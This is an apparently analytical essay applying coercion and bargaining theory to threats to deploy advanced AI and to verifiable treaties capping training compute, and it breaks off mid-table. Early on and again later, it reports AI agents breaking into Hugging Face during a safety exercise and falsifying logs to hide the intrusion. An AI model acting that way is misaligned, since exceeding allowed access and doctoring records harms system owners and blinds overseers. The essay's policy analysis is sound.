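# Conditional Deployment Threats and Verifiable Agreements to Limit AI

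## What a conditional deployment threat is and what an AI agreement would limit

A conditional deployment threat is a statement that one side will field, release or go on building a system unless the other side accepts specified limits. Governments have made such threats in arms control. In December 1979, the NATO allies decided to station 572 new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe in response to the Soviet SS-20 missile. In the communiqué announcing the decision, NATO (1979) also backed an American offer to negotiate limits on both sides' missiles, provided each side could check the other's compliance. NATO's summary of the decision, *Special Meeting of Foreign and Defence Ministers in Brussels* (1979), gives the aim of the talks as "to obviate the need for such deployments".

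In a hypothetical AI version, country A has a model that can do most of the work of an AI research team, and country B is some months behind. A's government announces that the model will start building its own successor on 1 June unless B accepts a cap on the size of new training runs and lets inspectors into its data centres. If B accepts, A will accept the same cap and inspectors and leave the model switched off.

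By late 2026, the most advanced AI systems can act for long periods without a person directing them. VOA, citing Reuters, described nearly 700 agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. No agreement between the United States and China limits how either country develops such systems. President Trump said in November that he and Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails", but neither side has given details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

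### Threats, offers and assurances

In its announcement, Country A threatens to do something Country B dislikes if B refuses. It also offers to hold back, or to grant B some benefit, if B does its part.

For either to work, B also needs an assurance, meaning a reason to believe that A will not carry out the threat if B complies. The economist Thomas Schelling thought that people who plan threats tend to neglect this. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle 2020) dates the start of sustained modern work on coercion to Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. In a chapter of that book, *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling argued that the object of a threat is to give somebody a choice. "One more step and I shoot" stops a man only if he believes that standing still will save him. If B thinks the model will start work on 1 June whatever B does, B gains nothing by signing. NATO's ministers were cautious about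 giving such an assurance in 1979, and undertook only to examine their missile requirements in light of what the talks achieved.

Schelling also divided threats by what the threatener wants. Deterrence means threatening another party to keep it from starting something. Compellence, Schelling's term, means threatening it to make it do something or stop what it is already doing. He thought compellence was harder, for reasons that apply directly to AI.

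One reason is that the compelling side has to move first. A driver who parks across a road can wait, since any collision is then the other driver's decision. To make him move, the other driver has to drive at him, fast enough to be unable to stop but early enough that the parked driver can still get out of the way. Often the only way to commit to an action is to begin it, so the compeller must be able to endure the harm his own pressure does to him for as long as it takes to work.

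A compellent threat also needs a deadline, because without one the target can put off complying indefinitely. The deadline must be long enough to make compliance possible but not so long that it makes compliance unnecessary. The demand is harder to specify, since "stop where you are" is clear but "go back" leaves open how far. Assurance is also harder to give. A party that deters shows good faith every day it does not shoot, whereas a party that compels has to convince the target that moving back a mile will not lead to a demand for a second mile, and it can offer little evidence of this in advance except a record of keeping its word.

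Country A's threat is compellent on this account because B is already training models, and A wants it to stop and to admit inspectors for the first time. A also faces a difficulty that Schelling illustrated with a man who holds a large bomb and threatens to throw it unless somebody moves. Nobody believes him until he throws it, and by then the damage is done. If A starts using its model in May to prove that it is serious, it has already carried out part of its threat, and B has less reason to comply.

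Once B has signed, A's threat becomes "If you break the cap, we resume." This is deterrence, and B can comply by carrying on as it is, which should make the threat more likely to work. However, Schelling's argument for this rests on reasoning and Cold War examples, not a systematic count of successes and failures, and he allowed that deterrence often fails too. Most commitments are vague about borderline cases, so a rival can begin with a violation too small to provoke a response and enlarge it gradually, without any single step seeming worth a crisis. For example, B might begin with a training run five per cent over the cap.

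### What an agreement can limit

A restraint agreement is an agreement to pause or limit AI development. Governments could apply the limits to chips, training, the abilities of the finished system or how people use it.

Chips are the most physical of these. Developers need thousands of expensive, specialised chips to train a leading model, so governments could count existing chips, gather them in known buildings and track new ones from the factory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes all three measures. The institute argues for halting the development of AI far smarter than humans.

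The draft also limits the size of training runs, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single steps of arithmetic that chips perform while training a model. It would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. The ceiling is low compared with the training runs of some 2025 models. By the figures that Scher and colleagues use, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. Negotiators could choose other numbers, and the draft lets the parties change them later.

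A cap of this kind becomes less effective over time because developers keep finding better methods and data, which let them get a more capable model from the same amount of computation. The draft would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or that would make the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors can count chips, but they would need interviews and whistleblowers to learn what a handful of researchers are working on, and the draft provides for both.

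Governments could instead limit what a model can do, for example by forbidding any system able to break into well-defended networks or to run AI research unsupervised. Such a rule addresses people's fears most directly, but it is much harder to write than a numerical cap. With a cap, B knows exactly where it has to stop, which removes some of the vagueness Schelling saw in compellent demands. But whether a model is "able to run AI research" depends on the test and on who gives it, and a developer could gradually approach that limit for years.

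The last possibility is to restrict release or military use but not development. The only point on which Trump and Xi are known to have agreed in substance is of this type. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation, and that competition for AI supremacy would continue. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

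Safety rules for companies are separate from an agreement to limit AI. Six American firms have signed an accord with the White House. The milestones reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) concern internal controls and outside auditors, so a firm could meet all of them while training ever larger models.

### What "deploy" can mean

To deploy a missile is to put it where a crew can fire it. For an AI system the word covers at least five different acts:

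- Continuing to train. The developer makes the model more capable or begins a larger one. Strictly this is development, but "we will keep building unless you accept limits" has the same form as any other conditional deployment threat.
- Using the model inside the company. Staff put it to work on code, experiments or the design of its successor, and outsiders may see nothing at all.
- Selling access. Customers send requests over the internet while the model stays on machines that the developer controls, so the developer can watch the use and cut it off.
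- Publishing the weights. These are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has a copy and enough chips can run it. The developer cannot call the copies back.
- Putting the model into military service, for instance in intelligence analysis, cyber operations or the control of weapons.

The type of deployment affects whom the threat harms and what the threatener gains by carrying it out. Publishing a model's weights would give a rival the model, while using the model secretly to speed up research would leave the rival further behind.

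The agreement also might not forbid the act that A threatens. A cap on new training runs doesn't affect existing models, and a ban on publishing weights still allows the developer to use the model internally. In the invented example, A threatens internal use and demands a training cap. B's negotiators would want the written agreement to cover internal use as well, because otherwise A could sign it, comply with the cap and still start using its model in June.

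### Why rivals who both prefer restraint may still race

Suppose countries A and B each choose between restraint and racing, and neither can see the other's choice in time to react. The numbers below rank the outcomes for each country from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | B restrains | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A restrains | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 1, B: 4 |
| A races | A: 4, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 2 |

A does better by racing whether B shows restraint (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both showed restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

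Scher and colleagues see AI developers in much this position. They write that those who fear the technology and build it anyway "are stuck in a collective action problem", and they cite Elon Musk, who has indicated that he takes part because the race would go on without him. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the two countries paused together while everyone else remained free to continue, some third party would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues, who want a worldwide halt, base these rough guesses on a comparison of models in 2025. But the argument depends only on the lead being short.

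The ranking is open to dispute. Anyone who believes, as Scher and colleagues do, that nobody could control a superintelligence built today would not put racing alone at the top, because the winner would lose along with everybody else. Swapping the 4 and the 3 makes joint restraint the best outcome and turns the game into a stag hunt, in which each side wants to restrain itself if it expects the other to, and races only if it fears the other will. Mutual confidence would then be enough for both sides to choose restraint, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side is tempted to cheat even when it trusts the other completely. Bessent's position, that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, fits the prisoner's dilemma better because it puts a high value on staying ahead.

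A country can make a conditional offer to try to escape the dilemma in the table. If each country holds back only as long as the other does, neither can race alone for long, so the real choice is between both holding back, with a payoff of 3 each, and both racing, with a payoff of 2 each. This requires verification, a way for each side to check that the other is keeping the agreement. Verification must be fast enough that the side keeping its word can respond to a violation before it loses its position.

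If B already expects A to race, it expects a payoff of 2, and A's warning that it will race unless B signs does not worsen B's prospects. If B signs in that case, it does so because of the offer. Schelling credits the political scientist J. David Singer with asking what the target of a threat would probably do if nobody threatened or offered it anything. The same question applies to the party making the threat. A's threat puts pressure on B only if A would otherwise have held back, or if A now proposes to deploy sooner or more dangerously than B had assumed.

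Signing a treaty does not change the payoffs either. Each side could still get its 4 by racing in secret while the other complied, and both know this before they sign. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer can fail because one of them would later gain by breaking it. We should therefore ask both whether a conditional deployment threat helps to obtain an agreement and whether it helps to keep one, and the answers may well differ. A model that frightens B into signing this year may be ordinary in two years, and a threat to deploy it would then deter nobody. Two rivals might also each be deterred from cheating by the other's readiness to resume, even if that readiness did not lead them to negotiate in the first place.

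## How a threat can produce an agreement, and what makes it believable

Negotiators compare a proposed agreement with what they would get without one. A conditional deployment threat makes having no agreement worse for the target, so the target may accept terms it would otherwise reject.

The political scientist James Fearon worked out the logic of this comparison for war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He asked why countries fight when war is costly and they could agree beforehand on whatever the war would have settled. In his simplest example, two players can divide $100 by agreement or go to war over it. War costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum, so it is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20). Both players therefore prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. Those splits make up the bargaining range, the set of deals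 that both sides prefer to no deal.

In the general version, countries A and B divide something worth 1 in total. A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. A prefers any share above *p* − *a* to fighting, and B prefers fighting only if A's share would exceed *p* + *b*. These limits are *a* + *b* apart, so the costs of war create the room for a deal. If A raises B's cost, the upper limit rises and B will concede more. If the same step also raises A's cost, the lower limit falls, and B can reasonably hold out for better terms because A now needs a deal more.

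Fearon could prove that a bargaining range always exists in war, given a few mild assumptions, because war destroys value. An AI race differs from a war because it also creates value, including profits, new medicines and military power. If both governments expect to gain from racing, there may be no terms that suit them both until one of them makes racing look worse.

### The follower's decision

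In the invented example from the previous section, country A leads in AI and threatens to deploy its model unless country B accepts a cap and inspectors. Suppose the outcome is worth 10 to B if it refuses and A does nothing, so that B goes on developing AI without limits, 7 if B accepts the limits and A does not deploy, and 4 if B refuses and A deploys.

B doesn't know whether A will carry out the threat. If B thinks the probability is *q*, refusing is worth 10 × (1 − *q*) + 4 × *q*, or 10 − 6*q*. B should sign when this is less than 7, which happens when *q* is greater than one half. For example, refusing is worth 7.6 at *q* = 0.4, so B refuses, but only 6.4 at *q* = 0.6, so B signs.

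B loses 3 points if it accepts the limits (10 less 7) and 6 if A deploys (10 less 4). The threshold is the first loss divided by the second, or 3/6. A can therefore lower the threshold by asking for less or by threatening something worse.

| A's demand and threat | B's payoff if it signs | B's payoff if A deploys | Belief B needs before it signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 7 | 4 | above 50% |
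| Milder limits | 8.5 | 4 | above 25% |
| Harsher limits | 5 | 4 | above 83% |
| More damaging deployment | 7 | 1 | above 33% |

A conditional offer can also produce an agreement. If A offers B something worth 4 points, such as access to A's medical models or the lifting of a trade restriction, signing is worth 11 points to B, and B accepts even if it thinks the threat is empty.

All these figures assume that A really will hold back once B signs, which B has its own reasons to doubt.

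### The leader's decision after a refusal

B's estimate of *q* depends on what A would want to do after a refusal. Suppose A gets 8 from an agreement, and after a refusal gets 5 from deploying or 3 from holding back. A prefers an agreement but will deploy if B refuses, and B can work this out. Now suppose A is more reluctant to deploy and would get 6 from holding back. Deploying would then leave A one point worse off than holding back, so B should expect A to hold back and should refuse.

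Game theorists consider any commitment credible if keeping it would be rational when the time comes. Patell and Guest (2026) explain this test in *Demonstrating Restraint*, drawing on the economist Reinhard Selten, and add that in practice governments may believe commitments that fail it.

Some threats are believable without any effort. When Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, Schelling remarked, nobody supposed that he had been up all night checking whether that was the right policy. Other threats take work to make believable, and some will look like bluffs whatever anybody does. An AI company that announces a commercial release for next month will be believed easily, since everyone expects it to sell its product. A government that threatens to switch on a model it has itself called dangerous has to persuade others that it would really do so.

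*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways to make a threat believable. Leaders can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they don't follow through. Or they can sink costs by paying for something now, such as mobilising troops.

### Tying hands with a public pledge

The simplest way for A to commit itself to carrying out its threat is a public pledge. Its president goes on television and names 1 June. If he then backs down, voters may think him weak and other governments may discount his next threat. Political scientists call these penalties audience costs. In the reluctant version of A, a penalty of 2 points would be enough to make A deploy, because the value of holding back would fall from 6 to 4 while deploying would still be worth 5.

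An AI pledge might not carry a penalty that large. Patell and Guest consider the opposite kind of promise, an American pledge not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking it, especially if the United States seemed to gain. Voters might be just as forgiving of a president who decided not to deploy a dangerous AI system, and some might be relieved. Investors who had paid for the system would probably be less forgiving, so a company may be able to commit itself more firmly than a government can.

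Fearon found that leaders in his model do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands creates a greater risk of war. The extra risk comes from the penalty for backing down. If B misjudges A and refuses, A has to choose between humiliation and a deployment it didn't want. Fearon also found that leaders in the model never bluff, which he treated as a puzzle because leaders in real crises sometimes do.

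In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, the political scientist Dan Reiter (2025) says that governments rarely do what the whole tradition describes. He thinks states want to keep the freedom to stay out of the wrong war and will usually accept a less believable threat to preserve it. He points out that every alliance treaty since 1945 leaves its members some room to decide whether a war obliges them to fight. He thinks states avoid some hand-tying devices precisely because they would work.

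Reiter limits his argument to commitments to go to war and expects people to bind themselves more readily where inflexibility does less harm. His evidence therefore applies to an AI threat to the extent that the government making it thinks deployment could be as bad as a war. A government might well commit itself in public if it feared only lost revenue or embarrassment, but if it feared losing control of the system, it would want a way out of the commitment, and B's diplomats would read the announcement closely for one.

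### Sinking costs in data centres

The obvious thing for A to spend money on is a data centre large enough to run the threatened system. Spending alone doesn't change A's choice after B refuses. If A threw away a sum worth 1 point, deploying and holding back would each be worth 1 point less, so the reluctant A would still hold back. The expense can help only by showing B which kind of leader it faces. To do that, as Fearon put it in his 1995 article, the signal must cost enough that a less determined country might not want to send it.

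The numbers above show when this works. Suppose B will refuse an agreement unless it sees A bear the expense. The reluctant A would get 6 without an agreement and 8 with one, so it would give up as much as 2 points to fool B. The determined A, which would get 5 from deploying, gains 3 from an agreement. An expense of 2.5 points therefore separates them, because only the determined A would find it worthwhile. But suppose the determined A values deployment more and would get 7 from it. It then gains only 1 point from an agreement, so any expense large enough to deter the reluctant A would deter the determined A too. In a dispute over land, the country that wants the land more is usually also more willing to fight for it, but with AI, the government most willing to deploy may be the one that cares least about getting limits.

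A finished data centre costs money, but it also makes deployment quicker and more profitable. Branislav Slantchev, a political scientist who studies military coercion, argues that military moves both sink costs and tie hands, and that scholars who looked only at the expense wrongly dismissed mobilisation as a signal. The same holds for computing. If the new centre raises the reluctant A's payoff for deploying from 5 to 7, A will now deploy if B refuses, and B can see the building by satellite.

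Companies build data centres anyway, which weakens this signal. B can't tell whether A built a data centre to back up its threat or A's firms built it to serve customers, and a bluffing government would have the same buildings. Spending on something with no commercial use, such as a secure military site for a single model, would be more informative.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, listed costly signals for AI in a 2023 brief and added two types to Fearon's pair. Instalment costs are incurred over time, for example by continuing to account for the chips in data centres. Reducible costs are up-front costs that the sender can partly recover, depending on what it does later. The brief's examples include investment in interpretable models. Most of the brief's examples, including public commitments to test models, would show that a country means to be careful. They could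 help A reassure B, but would do little to convince B that A is ready to deploy something dangerous.

### Automatic triggers and threats that leave something to chance

Schelling's solution for threats that nobody wants to carry out was to take away the choice. In a passage that Reiter quotes, he wrote that to make a threat as credible as possible, one should "leave as little room as possible for judgment or discretion". Reiter groups the devices Schelling described into five types: creating a risk that events get out of control, signing treaties and making public commitments, stationing small forces abroad whose deaths would draw the country into a war, appearing mad, and handing the decision to a machine.

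A could build an AI version of the machine by giving its model's weights to a foreign foundation, with instructions to publish them on 1 June unless inspectors have certified that B is complying. A could instead have software in its own data centre start the new system on that date, but B would have less reason to believe this threat, because A's engineers could have kept an off switch. Giving the weights away avoids this problem, but A could then end up punishing B even after B gives in. If B signs on 30 May and the inspectors need two weeks to certify compliance, the foundation will still publish the weights on 1 June.

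Governments have so far declined to do this with weapons. Reiter concludes that the best-known possible exception, a Soviet system called Perimeter, did not give computers the ability to start a nuclear war, though people often describe it as a doomsday machine that could order a nuclear launch by itself.

Appearing mad also has an AI counterpart, in which A's president could claim to believe that the warnings are nonsense and that nothing will go wrong. But Reiter judges that Mao, Khrushchev and Nixon all tried to look mad and failed. B's officials would also have heard the warnings from A's own scientists.

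A country that can't credibly threaten a disaster may still be able to threaten a risk of one. Schelling (1980) develops this idea in "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. No sane leader would start a nuclear war over a single city, but he might send troops close to the enemy's, knowing that a clash could spread without anyone ordering it. The danger then grows for as long as the other side holds out.

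Suppose A keeps its model working with few restrictions during the talks, and each week there is a 1 per cent chance that the model does serious damage outside the company. Over six months, the chance of at least one such accident is about 23 per cent. This threat is much easier to believe than a threat to cause the damage deliberately, because A only has to let the model keep working for another week. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents showed that accidents happen when developers give such systems room to act.

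If Reiter is right, the historical evidence for this tactic is weak. He finds that wars almost never start by accident, especially since 1945. He also finds that states have never deliberately created a risk of accidental war to gain an advantage, and that fear of such a war has almost never made a country back down. AI accidents may prove more common than accidental wars, which would make the risk more believable. But an accident in A's data centres would probably hurt A first, and A's public might demand a halt before B's government did.

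### Threatening with a system that might cause a catastrophe

The people who most want limits on AI often say that advanced systems could kill or disempower everyone. Can a government that believes this also threaten to deploy such a system?

One answer is that the warning makes the threat unbelievable. Schelling had made this criticism of "massive retaliation", the American policy of answering even minor attacks on allies with general nuclear war. As Reiter recounts it, the policy left the United States a choice between suicide and surrender, and an enemy who thought it would rather surrender an ally's territory had no reason to believe the threat. A similar problem arises with AI. The determined A gets 5 from a deployment that goes well and 3 from holding back. If a catastrophe is worth −100, deploying is better for A only when the chance of catastrophe is below about 2 per cent. If A's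 officials say that they put it at 10 per cent, and B believes them, deploying is worth −5.5 to A and B can safely ignore the threat. The threat would be more believable from a government whose officials privately thought the risk was 1 per cent and exaggerated it in public.

The threat can also be believable because racing is the default. The calculation above assumes that nothing bad happens if A holds back, but B has just refused limits and is building its own system. If B's system would carry the same 10 per cent risk, holding back is worth −7.3 to A, which is worse than the −5.5 from deploying. A would therefore rather deploy and at least be first. Elon Musk has given a similar reason for taking part in a race he considers dangerous, which is that it would go on without him. This suggests that people do act on such reasoning.

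The two answers rest on different assumptions about whether A's deployment would replace B's or add to it. If A's system would stop B's project or make it pointless, the total risk stays at 10 per cent and A should go ahead. If B deploys anyway, two systems each carry a 10 per cent risk, and the chance that at least one ends in catastrophe is 19 per cent. Deploying is then worth about −15 to A, so A does better to hold back even though B won't. A could hardly count on stopping B with a lead of only a few months, so I expect the threat to lose most of its credibility in a close race, at least if A's leaders calculate this way.

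A is partly compensated if B also believes in the danger, because B then has more to lose from A's deployment and needs less convincing. Suppose B thinks that A's system has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, that a catastrophe would be as bad for B as for A, and that B's own work is safe. B's payoff if A deploys falls from 4 to −6.4, and B should sign once it puts the chance of deployment above 18 per cent, so even a threat that A would probably not carry out could be enough.

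### When a threat adds nothing

If A would race by default, however, B has probably noticed. Before any threat, B already has some estimate of how likely A is to deploy without an agreement. If that estimate is 30 per cent, refusing limits looks worth 8.2 to B. A threat that raises the estimate to 60 per cent changes B's decision, but one that raises it only to 45 per cent doesn't, because refusing is still worth 7.3. If B had put the chance at 90 per cent from the start, refusing would have been worth only 4.6, and a believable offer of mutual limits would have been enough to get B to agree.

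The easiest deployment threats to believe are those that A would carry out for its own reasons, but B has probably already allowed for those, so announcing them may gain A little. A threat therefore helps A most when B was unsure about A's plans and the announcement resolves that uncertainty.

*Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) quotes Trump's promise that the United States will do "whatever it takes" to lead the world in AI, and Xi's call for "complete self-reliance" and mastery of all the core technologies. These slogans don't commit either country to any particular system. Still, a Chinese planner who takes Trump at his word will already expect American firms to deploy whatever they can build, so he would learn nothing new from a threat to do so.

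B can also respond to a threat by building faster. In the example, A's deployment hurts B by leaving it behind. If a crash programme kept B closer, so that B got 6 instead of 4 when A deployed, B would need to be 75 per cent sure that A would carry out the threat before signing. If the programme raised B's payoff to 8, no threat of this kind could work, because B would do better by refusing even if it were certain that A would deploy. A crash programme costs money, which lowers these figures somewhat, but B may want one anyway as insurance against the next threat.

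If A gives B time to decide, B can use that time to build, so delay favours B. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, an analysis for the RAND research institute, finds that once a developer has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. More countries and companies can then afford to copy it. A threat that would have worked at first may therefore be much weaker within a year, and by then A may face several followers.

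Building faster may also make B more careless. Patell and Guest warn that governments that fear American AI might develop and deploy their own systems more recklessly to keep up. If that happened, A's threat would have increased the danger A wanted to limit.

B will find it harder to catch up if A's lead helps A advance faster, for instance because its models speed up its research. Patell and Guest think a small lead could grow this way. A's threat would then be very strong, but B might decide to attack A's project while it still could. The analysts they cite disagree widely about how likely such an attack is.

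### Why talks can fail even when both sides would gain

Suppose A's threat is believable, B can't outbuild A, and there are terms that both would prefer to A's deployment. Fearon saw two convincing explanations of why rational governments might still fail to agree. Each side may know things the other doesn't and have a reason to lie about them, or one or both may have a reason to break the deal. He found a third explanation, that the thing in dispute can't be divided, less convincing.

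Private information causes trouble because a government can't reliably obtain it by asking the other side. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. This was true, but German leaders knew that Russia would say so whether or not it was true, and the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". In Fearon's model, a statement that carries no penalty for the government making it does not change the other side's demands or the risk of war.

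A would have the same difficulty describing its model. It wants B to think the model is powerful, so it would say so whether or not it was true. A could prove the claim by showing B how the model works, but then B would learn how to build one. Japan faced this problem before its war with Russia in 1904. Its army was much better than the Russians thought, and most historians think Japan would have settled for a compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it simply said its army was strong, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely.

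B also has private information. It will say that it can catch up in six months and that A's deployment would hardly hurt, and A has to decide how much to demand without knowing whether this is true. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to get 4 or 6 if A deploys, and B fully believes the threat. Moderate limits, worth 8 to A and 7 to B, are acceptable to B in either case. Harsh limits, worth 10 to A and 5 to B, are acceptable only if B is in the weaker position. If A gets 5 from deploying, the harsh demand is worth 7.5 to it on average, which is less than 8, so A should ask for the moderate limits. If A gets 7 from deploying, the harsh demand is worth 8.5 on average, so A should make it even though the talks will fail half the time. A higher payoff from deploying therefore makes A's threat more believable, but it can also lead A to make a demand that B may reject.

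Commitment problems remain even when neither side has secrets. In Fearon's $100 example, suppose that whoever attacks first wins three times out of four. A surprise attack is then worth $55 to either player ($75 less the $20 cost). To stop both from attacking, a deal would have to give each at least $55, but there is only $100 to share. Both would still prefer an even split to a war in which neither has the advantage of surprise, but neither can trust the other to honor the split.

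With AI, the surprise attack would be a secret training run. If a few months of cheating could produce a decisive lead, there may be few or no deals that both sides would keep. A's original threat doesn't deter such cheating, because it punishes B only for refusing to sign. Fearon doubted that the advantage of going first often rules out every deal in war. He thought it was more likely to narrow the range of deals and make other problems worse. The same may be true of AI if cheating takes long enough for inspectors to notice.

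Fearon's second commitment problem arises from shifts in power. A country that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to demand more later, so the declining country may fight now rather than accept a worse peace in the future. Powell (2006), a political scientist who reworked the theory, also concluded that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down. An AI lead that widens every month would be such a shift. Fearon noted that a rising country can sometimes solve the problem by limiting the sources of its own strength. This gives A a selfish reason to put its own training runs under the cap, since B may not sign an agreement that lets A pull further ahead.

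A and B may be able to bargain over who gets to superintelligence first, even though that seems impossible to divide. Fearon's example of such a dispute was the choice of a prince for the Spanish throne, which led to the Franco-Prussian War, but he thought that governments can nearly always add money or other issues to a bargain. When the United States bought Louisiana from France, Napoleon was paid, and threats of force in the US Senate apparently made him keener to sell. A and B could similarly divide chips, revenue and access to each other's models, or agree on dates. Fearon also observed that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out building contracts. Powell went further and argued that a bargaining range remains even when an issue can't be divided. A and B could in principle draw lots for the right to build the first superintelligence, although the loser would then have to let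 the winner build it.

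## Why the target must also believe the promise

The calculations so far assumed that country A would not deploy its model if country B accepted limits. B can't be sure of this. It might cap its training runs, let in inspectors and then find that A has deployed anyway. Suppose this outcome is worth 2 points to B. That is less than the 4 points B gets if it refuses and A deploys, because B would face the same model after giving up its best means of catching up.

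If B thinks that A will keep its promise with probability *a*, signing is worth 7*a* + 2 × (1 − *a*), or 2 + 5*a*. Refusing is still worth 10 − 6*q*, where *q* is the probability that A deploys after a refusal. B should therefore sign only if 10 − 6*q* is less than 2 + 5*a*.

| B's belief that A will deploy if B refuses | Value of refusing | Belief in A's promise that B needs before it signs |
| --- | --- | --- |
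| 100% | 4.0 | above 40% |
| 90% | 4.6 | above 52% |
| 75% | 5.5 | above 70% |
| 60% | 6.4 | above 88% |
| 50% | 7.0 | even certainty is not enough |

A more believable threat can make up for only some doubt about the promise. Even if B is certain that A will punish a refusal, B won't sign if it thinks A has only a one-in-three chance of keeping its promise.

Iraq's government complained of being in this position in the 1990s. Its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told United Nations weapons inspectors that Iraq had no guarantee against another attack "either if we implement or not implement" their demands. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), quote him as evidence that threats fail without believable promises. They also cite the political scientist Robert Jervis, who thought that the Bush administration undercut its threats in 2002 and 2003 by refusing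 to promise that Saddam Hussein could stay in power if he gave up forbidden weapons. The case isn't clear-cut, because some evidence suggests that Saddam expected other powers to restrain the United States, which would mean he doubted the threat as well.

### Why a stronger threat can weaken the promise

In the previous section, a reluctant A made its threat believable by building a data centre. But the data centre would be just as useful after B signed. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 8 to A, and the data centre raises the value of breaking it from 7 to 9.

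| | A holds back | A deploys without the data centre | A deploys with the data centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B refuses | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| B accepts | 8 | 7 | 9 |

A holds back without the data centre and deploys with it, regardless of what B does, so B has no reason to sign in either case.

The more believable a country makes its threat, the less believable its promise not to punish the target if it complies tends to become. Pauly (2024) calls this the assurance dilemma in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, a study of the Iranian nuclear negotiations. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly also applies the idea to attempts to stop nuclear programmes in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, and argues that coercion often fails because the target expects punishment even if it complies.

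A can make its promise credible by accepting a penalty that applies only if it deploys after B has complied. Any penalty above 1 point is enough, since it brings the value of breaking the agreement below 8. The threat is unaffected, because the penalty doesn't apply if A deploys after B refuses.

Whether A needs such a penalty depends on why it wants to deploy. The more determined A from the previous section fears being overtaken, so if B refuses, it gets only 3 points from holding back and will deploy for 5. If B signs, that danger largely disappears, and A does better by keeping the agreement (8 points) than by breaking it (7). Both its threat and its promise are therefore believable. If A wants military dominance instead, B's signature may make deployment more attractive, since no rival would then be close behind. B's intelligence services would therefore want to know A's motives as well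 as how powerful its model is.

### Fear of the next demand

A could keep its promise not to deploy and still return a year later with a new demand. States usually make compellent threats against much weaker opponents, yet these threats often fail. Sechser (2010) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that this is because a country that gives in also damages its reputation and may invite more demands. A challenger that understood this harm could make up for it with a side payment or by asking for less, but he argues that strong challengers are more likely to underestimate it and offer too little. His example is from 1939, when Finland rejected the demands of a far stronger Soviet Union, which then invaded.

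Suppose a reputation for yielding reduces the value of signing for B from 7 points to 5.5, even if A keeps its promise. B will now sign only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that A will carry out its threat, up from 50 per cent. If B puts the probability at 60 per cent, it will refuse, though A may have expected it to sign and a side payment worth 1 point would have changed its decision.

Cebul and colleagues agree that targets fear later demands but offer a simpler explanation of why targets refuse. In their account, B expects A to make intolerable demands whatever B does, so it doesn't think looking tough would stop them, and it gains nothing by giving up what it has now. If this account is right, a side payment alone may not be enough, and A also has to give B a reason to think the demands will stop.

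The historical record fits both explanations. As Cebul and colleagues report, Sechser found in 2016 that targets resist more often when the challenger is nearby, has been aggressive towards them before or can send its forces far from home. All three conditions make further demands more likely, but he acknowledged that his data could not prove that fear of them caused the resistance.

Limits on AI seem especially likely to make a target fear that conceding will invite further demands. Cebul and colleagues suggest that targets worry most about this when later disputes would resemble the present one, because a concession now shows how the target might behave next time. As algorithms improve, negotiators would have to lower a cap on training runs to keep it effective. A would then have an honest reason to return with stricter terms, and B might be unable to tell whether A was exploiting its earlier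 concession. They could reduce the problem by writing a schedule or formula for later reductions into the original agreement.

### A survey experiment on threats and promises

Cebul and colleagues tested their theory in a nationally representative online survey of 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Participants played policy advisers in an invented crisis set in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkaku Islands. China's leader said he looked forward to peaceful relations but threatened "active measures" if the United States refused.

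The researchers randomly varied two parts of the story. In the story, either China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and China had either kept an earlier agreement to divide another island group with Vietnam or pressed Vietnam for more. Participants rated how likely China was to carry out its threat, how likely it was to leave American forces alone if the United States gave in, and how firmly the United States should resist. The table gives the average effects before the researchers adjusted for participants' backgrounds.

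| Change to the story | Belief in the threat (5-point scale) | Belief in the promise (5-point scale) | Willingness to resist (4-point scale) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China has military superiority | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
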